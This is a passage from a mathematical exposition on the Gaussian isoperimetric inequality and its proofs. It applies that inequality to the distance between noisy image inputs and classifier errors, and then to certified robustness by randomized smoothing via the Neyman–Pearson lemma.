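where |x| is the length of x. As N grows with n fixed, this expression approaches exp(−|x|²/2), so the distribution approaches that of a standard normal vector.

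For a single coordinate (n = 1) on an ordinary sphere (N = 3), the exponent is zero and the coordinate is uniformly distributed between −√3 and √3. As N increases, the distribution approaches a bell curve. A standard normal variable exceeds 2.326 with probability 1%. For one coordinate of a random point on the sphere, that probability is zero for N = 3, about 0.49% for N = 10 and about 0.96% for N = 100.

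This sphere is different from the thin shell that contains nearly all noisy copies of a picture. For CIFAR-10, n stays at 3,072 while N goes to infinity, and only the proof uses the additional coordinates.

Let E be any set in n dimensions with Gaussian probability μ, and let Ê be the set of points on the sphere whose first n coordinates form a point in E. The share of the surface that Ê covers approaches μ as N grows. By Lévy's theorem, the r-neighbourhood of Ê, with distance measured along the surface, covers at least as much of the sphere as the r-neighbourhood of a cap with the same area as Ê.

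Dropping coordinates never increases the distance between two points, so any point of the sphere within r of Ê has first n coordinates within r of E. The neighbourhood of Ê therefore covers no more of the sphere than the set of points whose first n coordinates lie in E_r or on its edge, and the edge makes no difference in the limit. The share covered by that set approaches γ(E_r), so γ(E_r) is at least the limiting share covered by the expanded cap.

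The last step is to find how a cap expands. Let the cap consist of the points with first coordinate at most c. On a sphere of radius √N, an expansion by r along the surface raises this limit to

c cos(r/√N) + √(N − c²) sin(r/√N).

As N grows, the cosine approaches 1 and the second term approaches r, so the new limit approaches c + r. With N = 100 and c = −2.326, an expansion by 1 already moves the edge by 0.98. The cap's share of the surface approaches Φ(c) before the expansion and Φ(c + r) after it. Since the cap covers the same share as Ê, c approaches Φ⁻¹(μ), and the conclusion is

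γ(E_r) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r).

### Bobkov's proof, by way of coin tosses

Bobkov found a proof that does without Lévy's theorem. He replaced sets by functions f that take values between 0 and 1, and proved that

I(𝔼f) ≤ 𝔼√(I(f)² + |∇f|²),

where 𝔼 is the average over standard normal vectors and |∇f| is the steepness of f.

To recover the inequality for sets, let f equal 1 on E and fall linearly to 0 over a surrounding layer of thickness h. Inside E and beyond the layer, both terms under the root are zero, because I(0) = I(1) = 0 and f is flat. In the layer, the steepness is 1/h, so the average steepness is the layer's probability divided by h, which approaches γ⁺(E) as h shrinks to 0. The contribution from I(f) vanishes in the same limit, because I(f) never exceeds 0.4 and the layer's probability goes to 0. The inequality therefore becomes I(γ(E)) ≤ γ⁺(E).

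**A single coin.** Bobkov began with the simplest random input, a fair coin. Suppose that f equals a for heads and b for tails, and that half the difference between them plays the part of the steepness. The inequality becomes

I((a + b)/2) ≤ ½√(I(a)² + ((a − b)/2)²) + ½√(I(b)² + ((a − b)/2)²).

For a = 0 and b = 1, the left side is 0.399 and the right side is 0.5. For a = 0.4 and b = 0.6, the two sides are 0.3989 and 0.3991. The near-tie for close values follows from I·I″ = −1. O'Donnell expands the right side for a = α + δ and b = α − δ with a general function J in place of I, and finds

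J(α) + (J(α)J″(α) + 1)δ²/(2J(α)) + terms of order δ⁴.

With J = I, the δ² term is zero. Bobkov showed that I is the largest continuous function that satisfies the coin inequality and vanishes at 0 and 1.

The expansion works only when a and b are close. Bobkov handled larger gaps by squaring the inequality twice to remove the square roots, then using the convexity of (I′)². O'Donnell sketches an alternative that replaces the single coin toss with a random walk. The walk starts midway between a and b and moves up or down until it reaches one of them, with each step a small fraction δ of the distance from the midpoint to either end. The inequality holds for each step up to an error much smaller than δ². The walk takes 1/δ² steps on average, so the total error goes to zero as δ shrinks.

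The inequality extends from one coin to any number by induction. We split a function of n + 1 coins into two functions of n coins, one for each outcome of the last coin, and apply the inequality for n coins to both. We then combine the results using the fact that the average length of a collection of vectors is at least the length of their average (a version of the triangle inequality). This reduces the problem to the single-coin inequality for the averages of the two functions. The constants do not get worse at any step, so the same inequality holds for any number of coins, which is why the theorem does not depend on dimension.

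**From coins to Gaussian noise.** By the central limit theorem, the sum of k coin tosses with values ±1, divided by √k, approaches a standard normal variable. We can replace each of the n Gaussian coordinates with such a scaled sum. Reversing one coin changes the scaled sum by 2/√k, so half the resulting change in f is about 1/√k times the derivative of f in that coordinate. Squaring this and adding over the k coins gives the squared derivative, so the inequality for coins becomes the inequality for Gaussian noise as k grows.

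The inequality for coins is looser when applied directly to sets. The closest counterpart of a half-space is the set of coin sequences with at most a certain number of heads. Bobkov calculated that its boundary measure is about √2 times the minimum his inequality allows. For Gaussian noise, half-spaces attain the minimum exactly.

The inequalities for functions and for sets are equivalent if one may add a dimension. Latała explains that the inequality for a function f follows from applying the inequality for sets to the region below the graph of Φ⁻¹(f), which has one more dimension than the domain of f. The theorem for sets in the plane therefore implies the inequality for functions of one variable. The induction extends this to functions of any number of variables, including the indicator functions of sets, so the 3,072-dimensional result follows from the theorem in the plane.

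### Only half-spaces attain the minimum

The proofs above show that half-spaces have the least boundary, but leave open whether other sets have equally little. According to Mossel and Neeman's *Robust dimension free isoperimetry in Gaussian space*, Ehrhard proved about a decade after the original theorem that any sufficiently regular set with the minimum boundary measure is a half-space, and Carlen and Kerce extended the result to all measurable sets some 15 years later, ignoring differences of zero probability.

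Their argument builds on Ledoux's proof of Bobkov's inequality, which gradually blurs the set E. For t > 0, let f_t(x) be the probability that the point e^(−t)x + √(1 − e^(−2t)) z lands in E. When t is near 0, f_t is close to 1 inside E and close to 0 outside, and as t grows it flattens towards the constant μ. Ledoux showed that the average of √(I(f_t)² + |∇f_t|²) never rises as t increases. For a regular set, this average starts at γ⁺(E) and ends at I(μ), so γ⁺(E) ≥ I(μ), which is the boundary inequality.

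Carlen and Kerce found a lower limit for the total drop, in terms of the squared second derivatives of the function h_t = Φ⁻¹(f_t). If E has the minimum boundary measure, there is no drop, so these second derivatives are all zero and h_t is linear for every t > 0. The half-space w·x ≥ b has this property, since for it

h_t(x) = (e^(−t) w·x − b)/√(1 − e^(−2t)).

Removing the blur by letting t approach 0 shows that no other kind of set does.

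The same conclusion holds for the isoperimetric bound on the median. If the median adversarial distance of the noisy copies equals −Φ⁻¹(μ), then Φ⁻¹(v(r)) rises by exactly as much as r between radius 0 and the median. Its rate of increase is never below 1, so it must be 1 at almost every radius in that range. At almost all of these radii, the neighbourhood E_r therefore has the minimum boundary measure and is a half-space. Letting r shrink to zero shows that E is also a half-space.

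Even a single isolated error outside the half-space breaks the equality, because it lowers the median slightly without changing μ.

### Sets with nearly minimal boundary

A trained network will not have an exactly flat boundary, so near-equality is more relevant than equality. Let δ = γ⁺(E) − I(μ) be the excess boundary measure of E, and let the mismatch be the probability of the region where E differs from the best-fitting half-space of the same probability. Several theorems give upper bounds on the mismatch in terms of δ.

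| Work | Limit on the mismatch | Dependence on dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Cianchi and colleagues | C√δ | C depends on n, with no explicit value |
| Mossel and Neeman | C/√(ln(1/δ)) | none |
| Eldan | roughly C√(δ ln(1/δ)) | none |
| Barchiesi and colleagues | C√δ, with explicit C | none |

Cianchi, Fusco, Maggi and Pratelli obtained the best possible power of δ. But their proof reflects the set in one direction after another, which makes the constant grow at least exponentially with the dimension n. The result is therefore of no practical use for images with thousands of coordinates.

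Mossel and Neeman removed the dependence on dimension. They started from Carlen and Kerce's formula and showed that a small excess makes h_t nearly linear for some moderate t. They then had to undo the blurring to learn about E itself, a delicate step because it amplifies small differences. Their limit shrinks extremely slowly as δ falls. Halving it requires replacing δ with δ⁴, for example going from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻²⁴.

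Eldan (2013), in *A two-sided estimate for the Gaussian noise stability deficit*, proved a bound with the best power up to a logarithmic factor. Its constant depends on μ but, again, not on dimension. He compared sets by their centroids. The centroid of E is the integral of x over E, weighted by the Gaussian density. Among sets of probability μ, half-spaces have the centroid farthest from the origin, because all their points lie as far out as possible in one direction. If the errors lie symmetrically around the clean input, the centroid is at the origin.

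Barchiesi, Brancolini and Julin (2014), in *Sharp Dimension Free Quantitative Estimates for the Gaussian Isoperimetric Inequality*, removed the logarithm and gave an explicit constant. With s = Φ⁻¹(μ), and with boundary measure defined as above, their result is

mismatch² ≤ 96π(1 + s²) exp(−s²/2) δ.

One proof uses sets that minimize the boundary measure plus a small multiple of the squared length of the centroid. The added term favours sets with errors on opposite sides of the origin. Every minimizer consists of parallel stripes, whatever the dimension, which reduces the problem to one dimension. When the multiple is small enough, the only minimizers are half-spaces. The resulting theorem also shows that if a set has little excess boundary, the direction of its boundary varies little on average, weighted by the Gaussian density.

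The square root in these limits is unavoidable, because making a straight boundary wavy with a small slope ε increases its length only by a fraction of order ε² but moves its points by a distance of order ε.

The explicit constant lets us check when the theorem is informative. For μ = 0.01, the mismatch cannot exceed 0.02, because both sets have probability 0.01. The bound from Barchiesi and colleagues drops below 0.02 only when the boundary measure is within about 0.012% of the minimum. For μ = 1/2, the threshold is about 0.2%. They note that their constant is not the best possible, so the true thresholds may be less strict.

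When errors are rare, an error set's boundary measure must be very close to the minimum to show that the set resembles a half-space. Suppose the brightness classifier errs on pictures that are either too bright or too dark. At an error rate of 1%, its error set has a boundary measure of 0.0289, only 8.5% above the minimum, even though half of the errors are on each side of the clean input. At an error rate of one in a million, the excess is 2.7%. Barchiesi and colleagues use such two-sided sets to show that their bound has the best possible dependence on μ.

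### What closeness to the bound implies about a classifier

These stability theorems concern boundary measure, and a classifier with nearly minimal boundary measure can still have errors very close to nearly every noisy copy. An example is a classifier that errs in a half-space and in a fine grid of tiny balls. In n dimensions, the surface of a ball of radius ρ is proportional to ρ^(n−1) and its volume to ρⁿ, so for n ≥ 2, sufficiently small balls add almost nothing to either the boundary measure or the error rate. But if the grid is fine enough, nearly every noisy copy has an error within a tiny distance. The stability theorems allow this because they only describe where nearly all of the errors under noise lie, while the isoperimetric bound concerns the distance to the nearest error.

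A median distance close to the cap limits the boundary measure of E_r, but only on average over a range of radii. Suppose that a classifier errs on 1% of noisy copies and that its median adversarial distance is 2.21σ, 5% below the cap of 2.33σ. Between radius 0 and the median, Φ⁻¹(v(r)) rises from −2.33 to 0, so its average rate is 1.053 times the minimum. The boundary measure of E_r therefore exceeds the minimum by at most 5.3% on average over these radii.

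The explicit theorem begins to restrict a set's shape only when the excess falls to between 0.012% and 0.2%, so an excess of 5.3% is far too large for the theorem to show that such a classifier's error set resembles a half-space. For that, the median would have to be within a small fraction of a percent of the cap.

Ford and colleagues estimated the median distance from noisy images to the nearest error for five image classifiers, and the estimates were close to the cap. They searched for errors near each noisy copy, but a search can miss the nearest one, so the true medians may be lower. They also drew two-dimensional slices through the space of images, and in some of them the error region looked like a half-plane. The slices are separate evidence about the region's shape, though each shows only two directions out of thousands.

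If a classifier's median distance is 5% below the cap, no classifier with the same error rate at that noise level can have a median more than about 5.3% larger, whatever the shape of either classifier's error set.

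## Why the bound covers noisy inputs but not the clean one

The isoperimetric bound limits the distance from a typical noisy copy to the nearest error. The clean input x₀ is at the centre of the noise, but it does not resemble a typical copy. In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, nearly every copy is about 55σ from x₀, so a statement that holds for most copies can be far from true for x₀.

### Three error sets with the same error rate

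The following error sets all have μ = 0.01. Distances are in units of σ, so the isoperimetric cap is 2.33.

The first is a half-space, for which the clean distance and the median noisy distance both equal the cap.

The second consists of two parallel half-spaces on opposite sides of x₀, like the errors of the two-sided brightness classifier. Each boundary is −Φ⁻¹(0.005) = 2.58 from x₀. If t is the component of the noise at right angles to the boundaries, a noisy copy between them is 2.58 − |t| from the nearer one. The median of |t| is Φ⁻¹(0.75) = 0.67, so the median distance is 1.90. No point is farther from an error than the clean input, because it lies midway between the boundaries.

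The third error set contains every point at least R from x₀, so the correctly classified points form a ball. For n = 3,072, the squared length of the noise follows the chi-squared distribution with 3,072 degrees of freedom. Its 99th percentile is about 3,257, so R = √3257 ≈ 57.07. A noisy copy whose noise has length ℓ < R is R − ℓ from the nearest error. The median noise length is 55.42, so the median distance is 57.07 − 55.42 = 1.65.

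| Error set | Median distance from noisy copies | Distance from the clean input |
|---|---|---|
| One half-space | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Two parallel half-spaces | 1.90 | 2.58 |
| Everything outside a centred ball | 1.65 | 57.07 |

All three medians are within the cap of 2.33σ, but two of the clean distances exceed it, one by a factor of more than 24, so −σΦ⁻¹(μ) is not a cap on the clean distance. At σ = 0.1, a classifier with the third error set makes no mistake within 5.7 of the clean picture, yet half of the noisy copies are within 0.165 of a mistake.

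The bound does not give a minimum distance from x₀ to the nearest error either, because adding a tiny ball of errors next to x₀ hardly changes μ but brings the nearest error as close as we like.

### The cap that always holds

An error rate above zero does put some limit on the clean distance. Suppose the nearest error is at distance d from x₀. Then only noise of length d or more can produce an error, so

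μ ≤ P[σ|z| ≥ d].

Therefore, d is at most the radius of the ball around x₀ that contains a fraction 1 − μ of the noisy copies. The third error set reaches this limit, so no smaller limit can hold for every error set.

When n is large, the radius is close to σ(√n − Φ⁻¹(μ)/√2), or roughly σ√n. The error rate μ barely affects it. Even reducing μ from one in a hundred to one in a million raises the radius for CIFAR-10 only from 57.1σ to 58.8σ. Knowing that an error lies within this radius is also nearly useless as evidence of adversarial examples, since anyone who has seen the classifier mislabel a noisy copy already knows of an error at about that distance.

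The clean distance can approach this cap only if errors surround the clean input in a great many directions. Suppose a classifier errs whenever the first k coordinates of the noise have a combined length above a threshold chosen to keep μ at 0.01. With k = 1, the error region is the pair of half-spaces, and with k = 3,072, it is the outside of the ball.

| Directions k | Median distance from noisy copies | Distance from the clean input |
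|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.90 | 2.58 |
| 2 | 1.86 | 3.03 |
| 10 | 1.76 | 4.82 |
| 100 | 1.69 | 11.65 |
| 3,072 | 1.65 | 57.07 |

Even with errors on all sides in 100 directions, the clean distance is only five times what the linear formula gives.

Testing a classifier at several noise levels can reveal an error set like the outside of the ball. If we lower σ by 5%, the error rate for the half-space falls from 1% to 0.72%, while the rate for the outside of the ball falls below one in ten billion. If we raise σ by 5%, the half-space's rate rises to 1.3%, while the rate for the outside of the ball jumps to 93%. The rate for the outside of the ball changes so sharply because nearly all the noise vectors have about the same length, so most noisy copies cross the boundary at about the same σ.

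### When one of the two regions is convex

A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. If either the error set or the correctly classified region is convex, −σΦ⁻¹(μ) bounds the clean distance, from above in one case and from below in the other.

Let p be the error nearest to x₀, at distance d, and draw the hyperplane through p at right angles to the line from x₀ to p. The half-space beyond it has probability Φ(−d/σ). The error set can differ from this half-space by including points on the near side and by leaving out points on the far side, so

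μ = Φ(−d/σ) + P[error on the near side] − P[correct on the far side].

The linear formula d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ) is exact if near-side errors and far-side correct points are equally probable. If near-side errors are more probable, d is larger than the formula gives, and if far-side correct points are more probable, d is smaller. Convexity makes one of these two probabilities zero.

**A convex error set.** Suppose there were an error q on the near side. By convexity, every point on the line from p to q would be an error too. But this line leaves p at less than a right angle to the direction of x₀, so its first stretch is closer to x₀ than p is, which contradicts the choice of p as the nearest error. There are therefore no near-side errors, μ is at most Φ(−d/σ), and

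d ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

For example, a classifier might err only when two particular pixel values both rise by at least 1.28σ. Each rise has a 10% probability, so μ is 1%. The nearest error is 1.28√2σ ≈ 1.81σ from the clean input, which is closer than the 2.33σ that the linear formula gives.

**A convex correct region.** All points closer to x₀ than d are correct, so the correct region contains a ball of radius d that touches p. A convex region has a supporting hyperplane at each point of its edge, meaning a hyperplane through that point with the entire region on one side. The supporting hyperplane at p cannot cut into the ball, so it must be tangent to the ball at p, and it is therefore the hyperplane drawn above. No correct points lie beyond it, μ is at least Φ(−d/σ), and

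d ≥ −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

The correct region is convex when the errors fill the pair of half-spaces or the outside of the ball. It is also convex for a linear classifier with more than two classes, because it is the intersection of several half-spaces. This convexity is why the nearest error in the ten-class example at σ = 0.1 could not be closer than 0.233.

Neural networks do not meet the second condition exactly. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) mixed pictures that an ImageNet network had given the same label, using random proportions. Mixtures of two pictures kept the label about 80% of the time, but mixtures of five or more usually lost it. The researchers could also always connect two pictures with the same label by a path along which the label never changed. This connectedness does not help here, however, because the correct region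 is connected in all three examples above.

The mixing test compares photographs that are far apart, whereas the linear formula depends only on the region that the noise reaches. Ford and colleagues provide more local evidence, about the error set of one CIFAR-10 picture. At σ = 0.05, a network mislabelled about 1.7% of the noisy copies. The average of a large number of these errors was only 0.33 from the clean picture, compared with about 2.8 for a typical noisy copy, and the network mislabelled it too. A convex error set would produce this result, since it contains every average of its points. The nearest error they found was 0.12 from the clean picture, and the linear formula gives 0.106. One picture cannot establish a general rule, and a set can pass this test without being convex.

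### Nearly flat boundaries

Exact convexity is a lot to ask, but a boundary that is close to flat gives an approximate version of the linear formula. Franceschi and colleagues call a boundary "locally approximately flat" if, inside a ball of radius η around x₀, it stays between two parallel hyperplanes at distances (1 − γ)d and (1 + γ)d. They use this condition to extend their results for linear classifiers, up to constant factors. It also gives a sharper statement with the exact normal probabilities. If a negligible share of the noisy copies falls outside the ball, μ lies between the probabilities of the two half-spaces, and so

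−σΦ⁻¹(μ)/(1 + γ) ≤ d ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ)/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.1, σ = 0.1 and μ = 0.01, the nearest error is between 0.211 and 0.258 from the clean input.

The word "locally" is a little misleading here, because the boundary has to stay flat over the whole region the noise reaches. For fewer than one in a million noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 picture to fall outside the ball, η must be about 5.9, which is 25 times the distance to the nearest error. Franceschi and colleagues point out that their results still hold if the condition is met only with high probability, so a few irregular patches don't invalidate them.

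Fawzi and colleagues expressed flatness through curvature in their 2016 paper on random directions. At each point of the boundary between two classes, they take the largest ball that touches the boundary there and fits entirely on one side. They do the same for the other side and keep the smaller radius. The smallest radius found anywhere on the boundary is ρ, and the curvature is κ = 1/ρ. A hyperplane has κ = 0, and a sphere of radius R has κ = 1/R. For a random direction in n dimensions, their condition is

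κd ≤ 0.2/(ζn),

where ζ is a number, at least 1, that depends on how certain the conclusion has to be. The condition must hold for every wrong class near enough to matter. This is the condition behind their √n result for random directions.

The factor of n comes from the distance to the boundary along a random direction. Such a direction is almost parallel to the boundary, so a flat boundary is about √n·d away along it. Over a sideways distance s, a sphere of radius ρ curves away from its tangent plane by about s²/(2ρ). With s = √n·d, this gap is nd²/(2ρ), which the condition keeps below a tenth of d. For a CIFAR-10 image with its nearest error at distance 0.233, ρ must be at least about 3,600, more than 60 times the distance from an all-black image to an all-white one.

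The same geometry applies to Gaussian noise, which moves a picture sideways by about σ√n. As long as ρ is much larger than this, the clean distance differs from −σΦ⁻¹(μ) by at most about nσ²κ/2. For CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.1, a ρ of about 660 keeps the difference below 10% of 0.233.

These requirements are so strict because they allow for a boundary that bends at the maximum rate in every direction at once. A real boundary bends by different amounts in different directions. Near the nearest error, we can describe it by n − 1 principal curvatures c₁, c₂, …, one for each of a set of perpendicular directions along the boundary. Count a curvature as positive if the boundary bends away from x₀ and negative if it bends around x₀. A sideways movement uᵢ in direction i then shifts the boundary by cᵢuᵢ²/2. Under the noise, uᵢ² has mean σ², so for mild bending

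−σΦ⁻¹(μ) ≈ d + ½σ²(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ₋₁).

Opposite bends cancel, and a few sharply curved directions have little effect. At σ = 0.1, ten directions that all bend the same way with a radius of 1 change the result by 0.05. A slight bend in every direction can have a larger effect. A radius of 100 in all 3,071 directions changes the result by 0.15.

The measured curvatures mostly support the linear formula. In the 2017 study, Fawzi and colleagues computed the principal curvatures near 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures for two networks and found that the large majority were approximately zero. Where the boundary did curve, it mostly bent around the clean picture, which by the formula above would make the clean distance somewhat larger than −σΦ⁻¹(μ). Paiton and colleagues found curvature of both signs at every boundary point they examined, and less curvature along random directions than along the directions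 in which errors are nearest. Training a network on adversarial examples made the boundary flatter.

Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) likewise conclude in their survey, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, that networks behave much like linear classifiers along most random directions. They add that a curved boundary is not necessarily easier to attack than a flat one, because the difficulty depends on how far away the boundary is.

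The global curvature κ is much harder to measure, and the 2016 paper tested a consequence of it instead. Fawzi and colleagues searched for the nearest error within randomly chosen subspaces that had as few as a hundredth of the dimensions. If the boundary is flat, the distance in the smallest of these subspaces should be about ten times the distance in the full space. Across four networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, the average distance was within 10% of the prediction. The boundaries were also nearly straight in two-dimensional slices, except where the boundaries of two classes meet. This is good evidence that flatness is a useful approximation in random subspaces, but it does not rule out strong bending in particular directions.

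### An exception on MNIST

In one network, resistance to small changes did not go along with accuracy under noise. Ford and colleagues compared an ordinarily trained MNIST network with one that other researchers had trained adversarially to withstand small ℓ∞ changes, in which no pixel value changes by more than a set limit.

| Test | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
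| Clean digits | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| "Pepper" noise on random pixels | 81.4% | 27.5% |
| Random small distortions of shape | 89.5% | 93.2% |

The adversarially trained network made about seven times as many errors under Gaussian noise, even though it was more robust to small adversarial changes. Ford and colleagues attribute this to thresholding, which means rounding each pixel to black or white. MNIST pixels are mostly pure black or pure white, so a network can use thresholding to become robust to small ℓ∞ changes, and this network appears to do so.

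An idealized example shows how thresholding affects a clean input differently from its noisy copies. Suppose that every pixel value of a digit is exactly 0 or 1 and that the classifier first rounds each value at 0.5. A change of ℓ2 length below 0.5 cannot push any value across the threshold, so the clean input is at least 0.5 from the nearest error. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 pushes each value across with probability Φ(−0.5/0.3), or 4.8%. That is about 37 of the 784 values, and rounding turns each of them into a fully black or white speck.

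If the specks cause errors on 21.8% of the noisy copies, the linear formula gives a clean distance of 0.3 × 0.78 ≈ 0.234, less than half the true minimum. The theorem still holds for the noisy copies, at least half of which must be within 0.234 of an error. They are vulnerable because a typical copy has about 26 pixel values within 0.05 of the threshold, and a change with a total length of about 0.25 can move them all across it.

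This simplifies the actual case, since real digits have grey edges and the 78.2% is an average over many digits with different error rates. But rounding is a simple operation that a network can learn, so the clean distance can exceed −σΦ⁻¹(μ) without a contrived arrangement such as a perfect ball of correct points.

### Do errors under noise imply adversarial examples?

Ford and colleagues write that a non-zero error rate in Gaussian noise "logically implies" small adversarial changes to noisy images. The claim is correct when restricted to noisy images in this way. For any classifier, the theorem guarantees that an adversarial change of size at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ) exists for at least half of the noisy copies.

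The paper's title calls adversarial examples a natural consequence of test error in noise, which is a broader claim than the theorem proves. Most work on adversarial examples starts from clean pictures, and for those the theorem only caps the distance to the nearest error at roughly σ√n. The rest of the argument is empirical. The researchers measured error rates under noise, applied the linear formula, and found errors near clean CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures at about the predicted distances. The broader claim is therefore only as well supported as the assumption that these networks' decision boundaries are nearly flat over the reach of the noise.

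That evidence comes from several kinds of measurement and is fairly strong for the networks researchers have examined. It might not apply to a classifier of a different design, just as it did not apply to the MNIST network. Ford and colleagues allow for this in an appendix, where they say that substantial ℓ2 robustness on ImageNet will probably require near-perfect accuracy under large Gaussian noise, unless the classifier departs significantly from linearity.

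A designer could therefore try to move errors away from clean pictures without lowering the error rate under noise. The theorem allows this, but the boundary would have to bend around each clean picture in many directions. The isoperimetric bound would still limit how far the noisy copies are from the nearest error.

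## The same number as a guarantee: randomized smoothing

A low error rate under noise guarantees the robustness of a second classifier, which takes a majority vote of the first one's answers on noisy copies of the input. It does not guarantee that the first classifier is itself robust at the clean input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that in the two-class case the vote stays correct at every point within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of the clean input. This distance equals the isoperimetric cap on how far the first classifier's nearest error can be, but for the vote it is a minimum.

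### The smoothed classifier

Start with any classifier f, called the base classifier. To label a point x, the smoothed classifier g considers all the noisy copies of x and chooses the label that f gives to the largest share of them:

g(x) = the label c for which P[f(x + σz) = c] is largest.

Keep the error set E of the base classifier fixed, and let μ(x) be the probability that a noisy copy of x lands in E. At the clean input, μ(x₀) is the noise error rate μ. With two classes, the smoothed classifier is correct wherever μ(x) is below one half. The theorem states that if μ < 1/2, then

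μ(x₀ + δ) < 1/2 for every change δ of length less than −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

The result still holds with more than two classes, because a label with more than half the votes has more than any other label. Cohen and colleagues write the radius as σΦ⁻¹(p), where p = 1 − μ is the share of correct votes. The two expressions are equal because the bell curve is symmetric.

Lecuyer and colleagues had proposed certifying a classifier this way slightly earlier, under the name PixelDP, with a guarantee based on differential privacy. Another group then improved the guarantee using information theory. Both guarantees gave smaller radii than necessary, and Cohen and colleagues found the largest radius that the vote shares alone can justify.

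### Proof by the Neyman–Pearson lemma

Moving the input from x₀ to x₀ + δ moves every noisy copy by δ. Among all error sets that have probability μ before the move, the proof finds the one whose probability increases most.

At a point u, divide the density of the moved cloud by the density of the original one. The ratio is

exp((δ·(u − x₀) − |δ|²/2)/σ²).

The ratio depends only on how far u lies from x₀ in the direction of δ, and it increases with that distance. The points where the ratio is at least k therefore form a half-space that extends in the direction of δ, with its boundary perpendicular to δ. We choose k so that this half-space, H, has probability μ under the original noise. Its boundary is then −σΦ⁻¹(μ) from x₀.

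Now compare H with any other error set E of probability μ. The part of E outside H and the part of H outside E have the same original probability, q, because E and H have equal probabilities and share the rest. The move multiplies the density by at least k everywhere in H and by less than k everywhere else. After the move, the part of H outside E has probability at least kq, and the part of E outside H has probability at most kq. Adding the shared part to both gives

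P[x + δ ∈ E] ≤ P[x + δ ∈ H],

where x is a noisy copy of x₀.

This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933, which statisticians use to choose between two possible sources of an observation. For a given false-alarm rate, the best test raises the alarm when the ratio of the two densities is high enough. Here μ is the false-alarm rate, and the error set is the region where the test raises the alarm.

The last step is to calculate the probability of H after the move. The centre of the noise is now closer to the boundary by |δ|, so

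μ(x₀ + δ) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + |δ|/σ).

The right-hand side is below one half exactly when |δ| < −σΦ⁻¹(μ), which proves the theorem. For σ = 0.1 and μ = 0.01, at most 9.2% of the votes are wrong at a distance of 0.1 from the clean input, and at most 37% at a distance of 0.2. The guarantee ends at 0.233, where the bound reaches 50%.

No larger radius can be guaranteed without more information about the base classifier. For any δ longer than −σΦ⁻¹(μ), a base classifier whose error set is the half-space H has the same error rate at x₀, but its smoothed version is wrong at x₀ + δ. The proof uses only the base classifier's vote shares. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls this the "black-box" property that lets the method work with any classifier unmodified.

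### The Lipschitz form

The last inequality holds for noise centred at any point, so we can apply it from x to x′ and from x′ to x. Together the two versions give

|Φ⁻¹(μ(x)) − Φ⁻¹(μ(x′))| ≤ |x − x′|/σ.

Formally, Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed score is 1/σ-Lipschitz, meaning it changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. Cohen and colleagues credit this form to two other groups, led by Levine and by Salman, who published it in 2019 for any function with values between 0 and 1. The radius follows because Φ⁻¹(μ) has to rise to zero before the vote can change, and at a rate of at most 1/σ this takes a distance of at least −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

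For small movements, the Lipschitz form limits the slope of μ(x), the share of wrong votes, to I(μ(x))/σ, where I is the Gaussian isoperimetric profile. With σ = 0.1 and μ = 0.01, moving the input by 0.001 therefore raises this share from 1% to at most about 1.027%. The same figure was the minimum when the error set widened by 0.001.

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, used the Lipschitz argument to let the noise level vary from one picture to another. The guarantee holds if the noise level is constant throughout the certified ball, because the classifier behaves like an ordinary smoothed classifier there. To ensure this, they chose the noise level with a second smoothed classifier, which has its own certified radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii. They also formalized their proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

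### The radius for many classes

With many classes, the correct label can win the vote with less than half of it. Let p_A be the correct label's share at x₀ and p_B the largest share of any wrong label. After a move of length r, the correct label keeps a share of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), and no wrong label has more than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). The two limits meet at

r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

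so the smoothed classifier keeps the correct label within this radius. With two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula reduces to −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

The difference can be large when the wrong votes are scattered. If the correct label gets 60% of the votes and no wrong label gets more than 10%, the two-class formula gives a radius of 0.25σ and the multi-class formula gives 0.77σ. If the correct label's share drops to 40%, the two-class formula gives no guarantee, but the multi-class radius is still 0.51σ. The certification procedure of Cohen and colleagues still treats all wrong votes as if they went to one label, because that requires estimating only one probability.

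### Why a maximum and a minimum can be the same number

| | Isoperimetric bound | Randomized smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | the base classifier | the majority vote |
| Starting point | a typical noisy copy | the clean input |
| Distance to the nearest error | median at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ) | at least −σΦ⁻¹(μ) |

The two results concern different classifiers and different starting points, so they can't contradict each other. They are also closely related. For a change δ of length r,

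P[x + δ ∈ E] ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/σ) ≤ P[d(x, E) ≤ r].

The left-hand side is the chance that one fixed change turns a noisy copy into an error. The right-hand side is the chance that some change of length at most r does so, where the change may be different for each noisy copy. The right-hand side is at least as large because an attacker of the noisy copies can see the noise before choosing a change, whereas an attacker of the smoothed classifier cannot.

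For a two-class linear classifier, knowing the noise does not help in choosing δ, because the nearest error lies in the same direction w from every point. If δ points along w, both inequalities become equalities. Smoothing also leaves the classifier unchanged, because most noisy copies of any point lie on the same side of the boundary as the point. The certified radius is therefore the exact distance from the clean input to the nearest error.

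### An error next to the clean input

If the boundary is curved or broken, the vote can be robust even though the base classifier has an error right next to x₀. Suppose σ = 0.1, and let t be a point's signed distance from x₀ along a fixed direction. The base classifier errs only when t is between 0.001 and about 0.0035, so its error set is a thin flat sheet beside x₀. About 1% of noisy copies land in the sheet, so μ ≈ 0.01.

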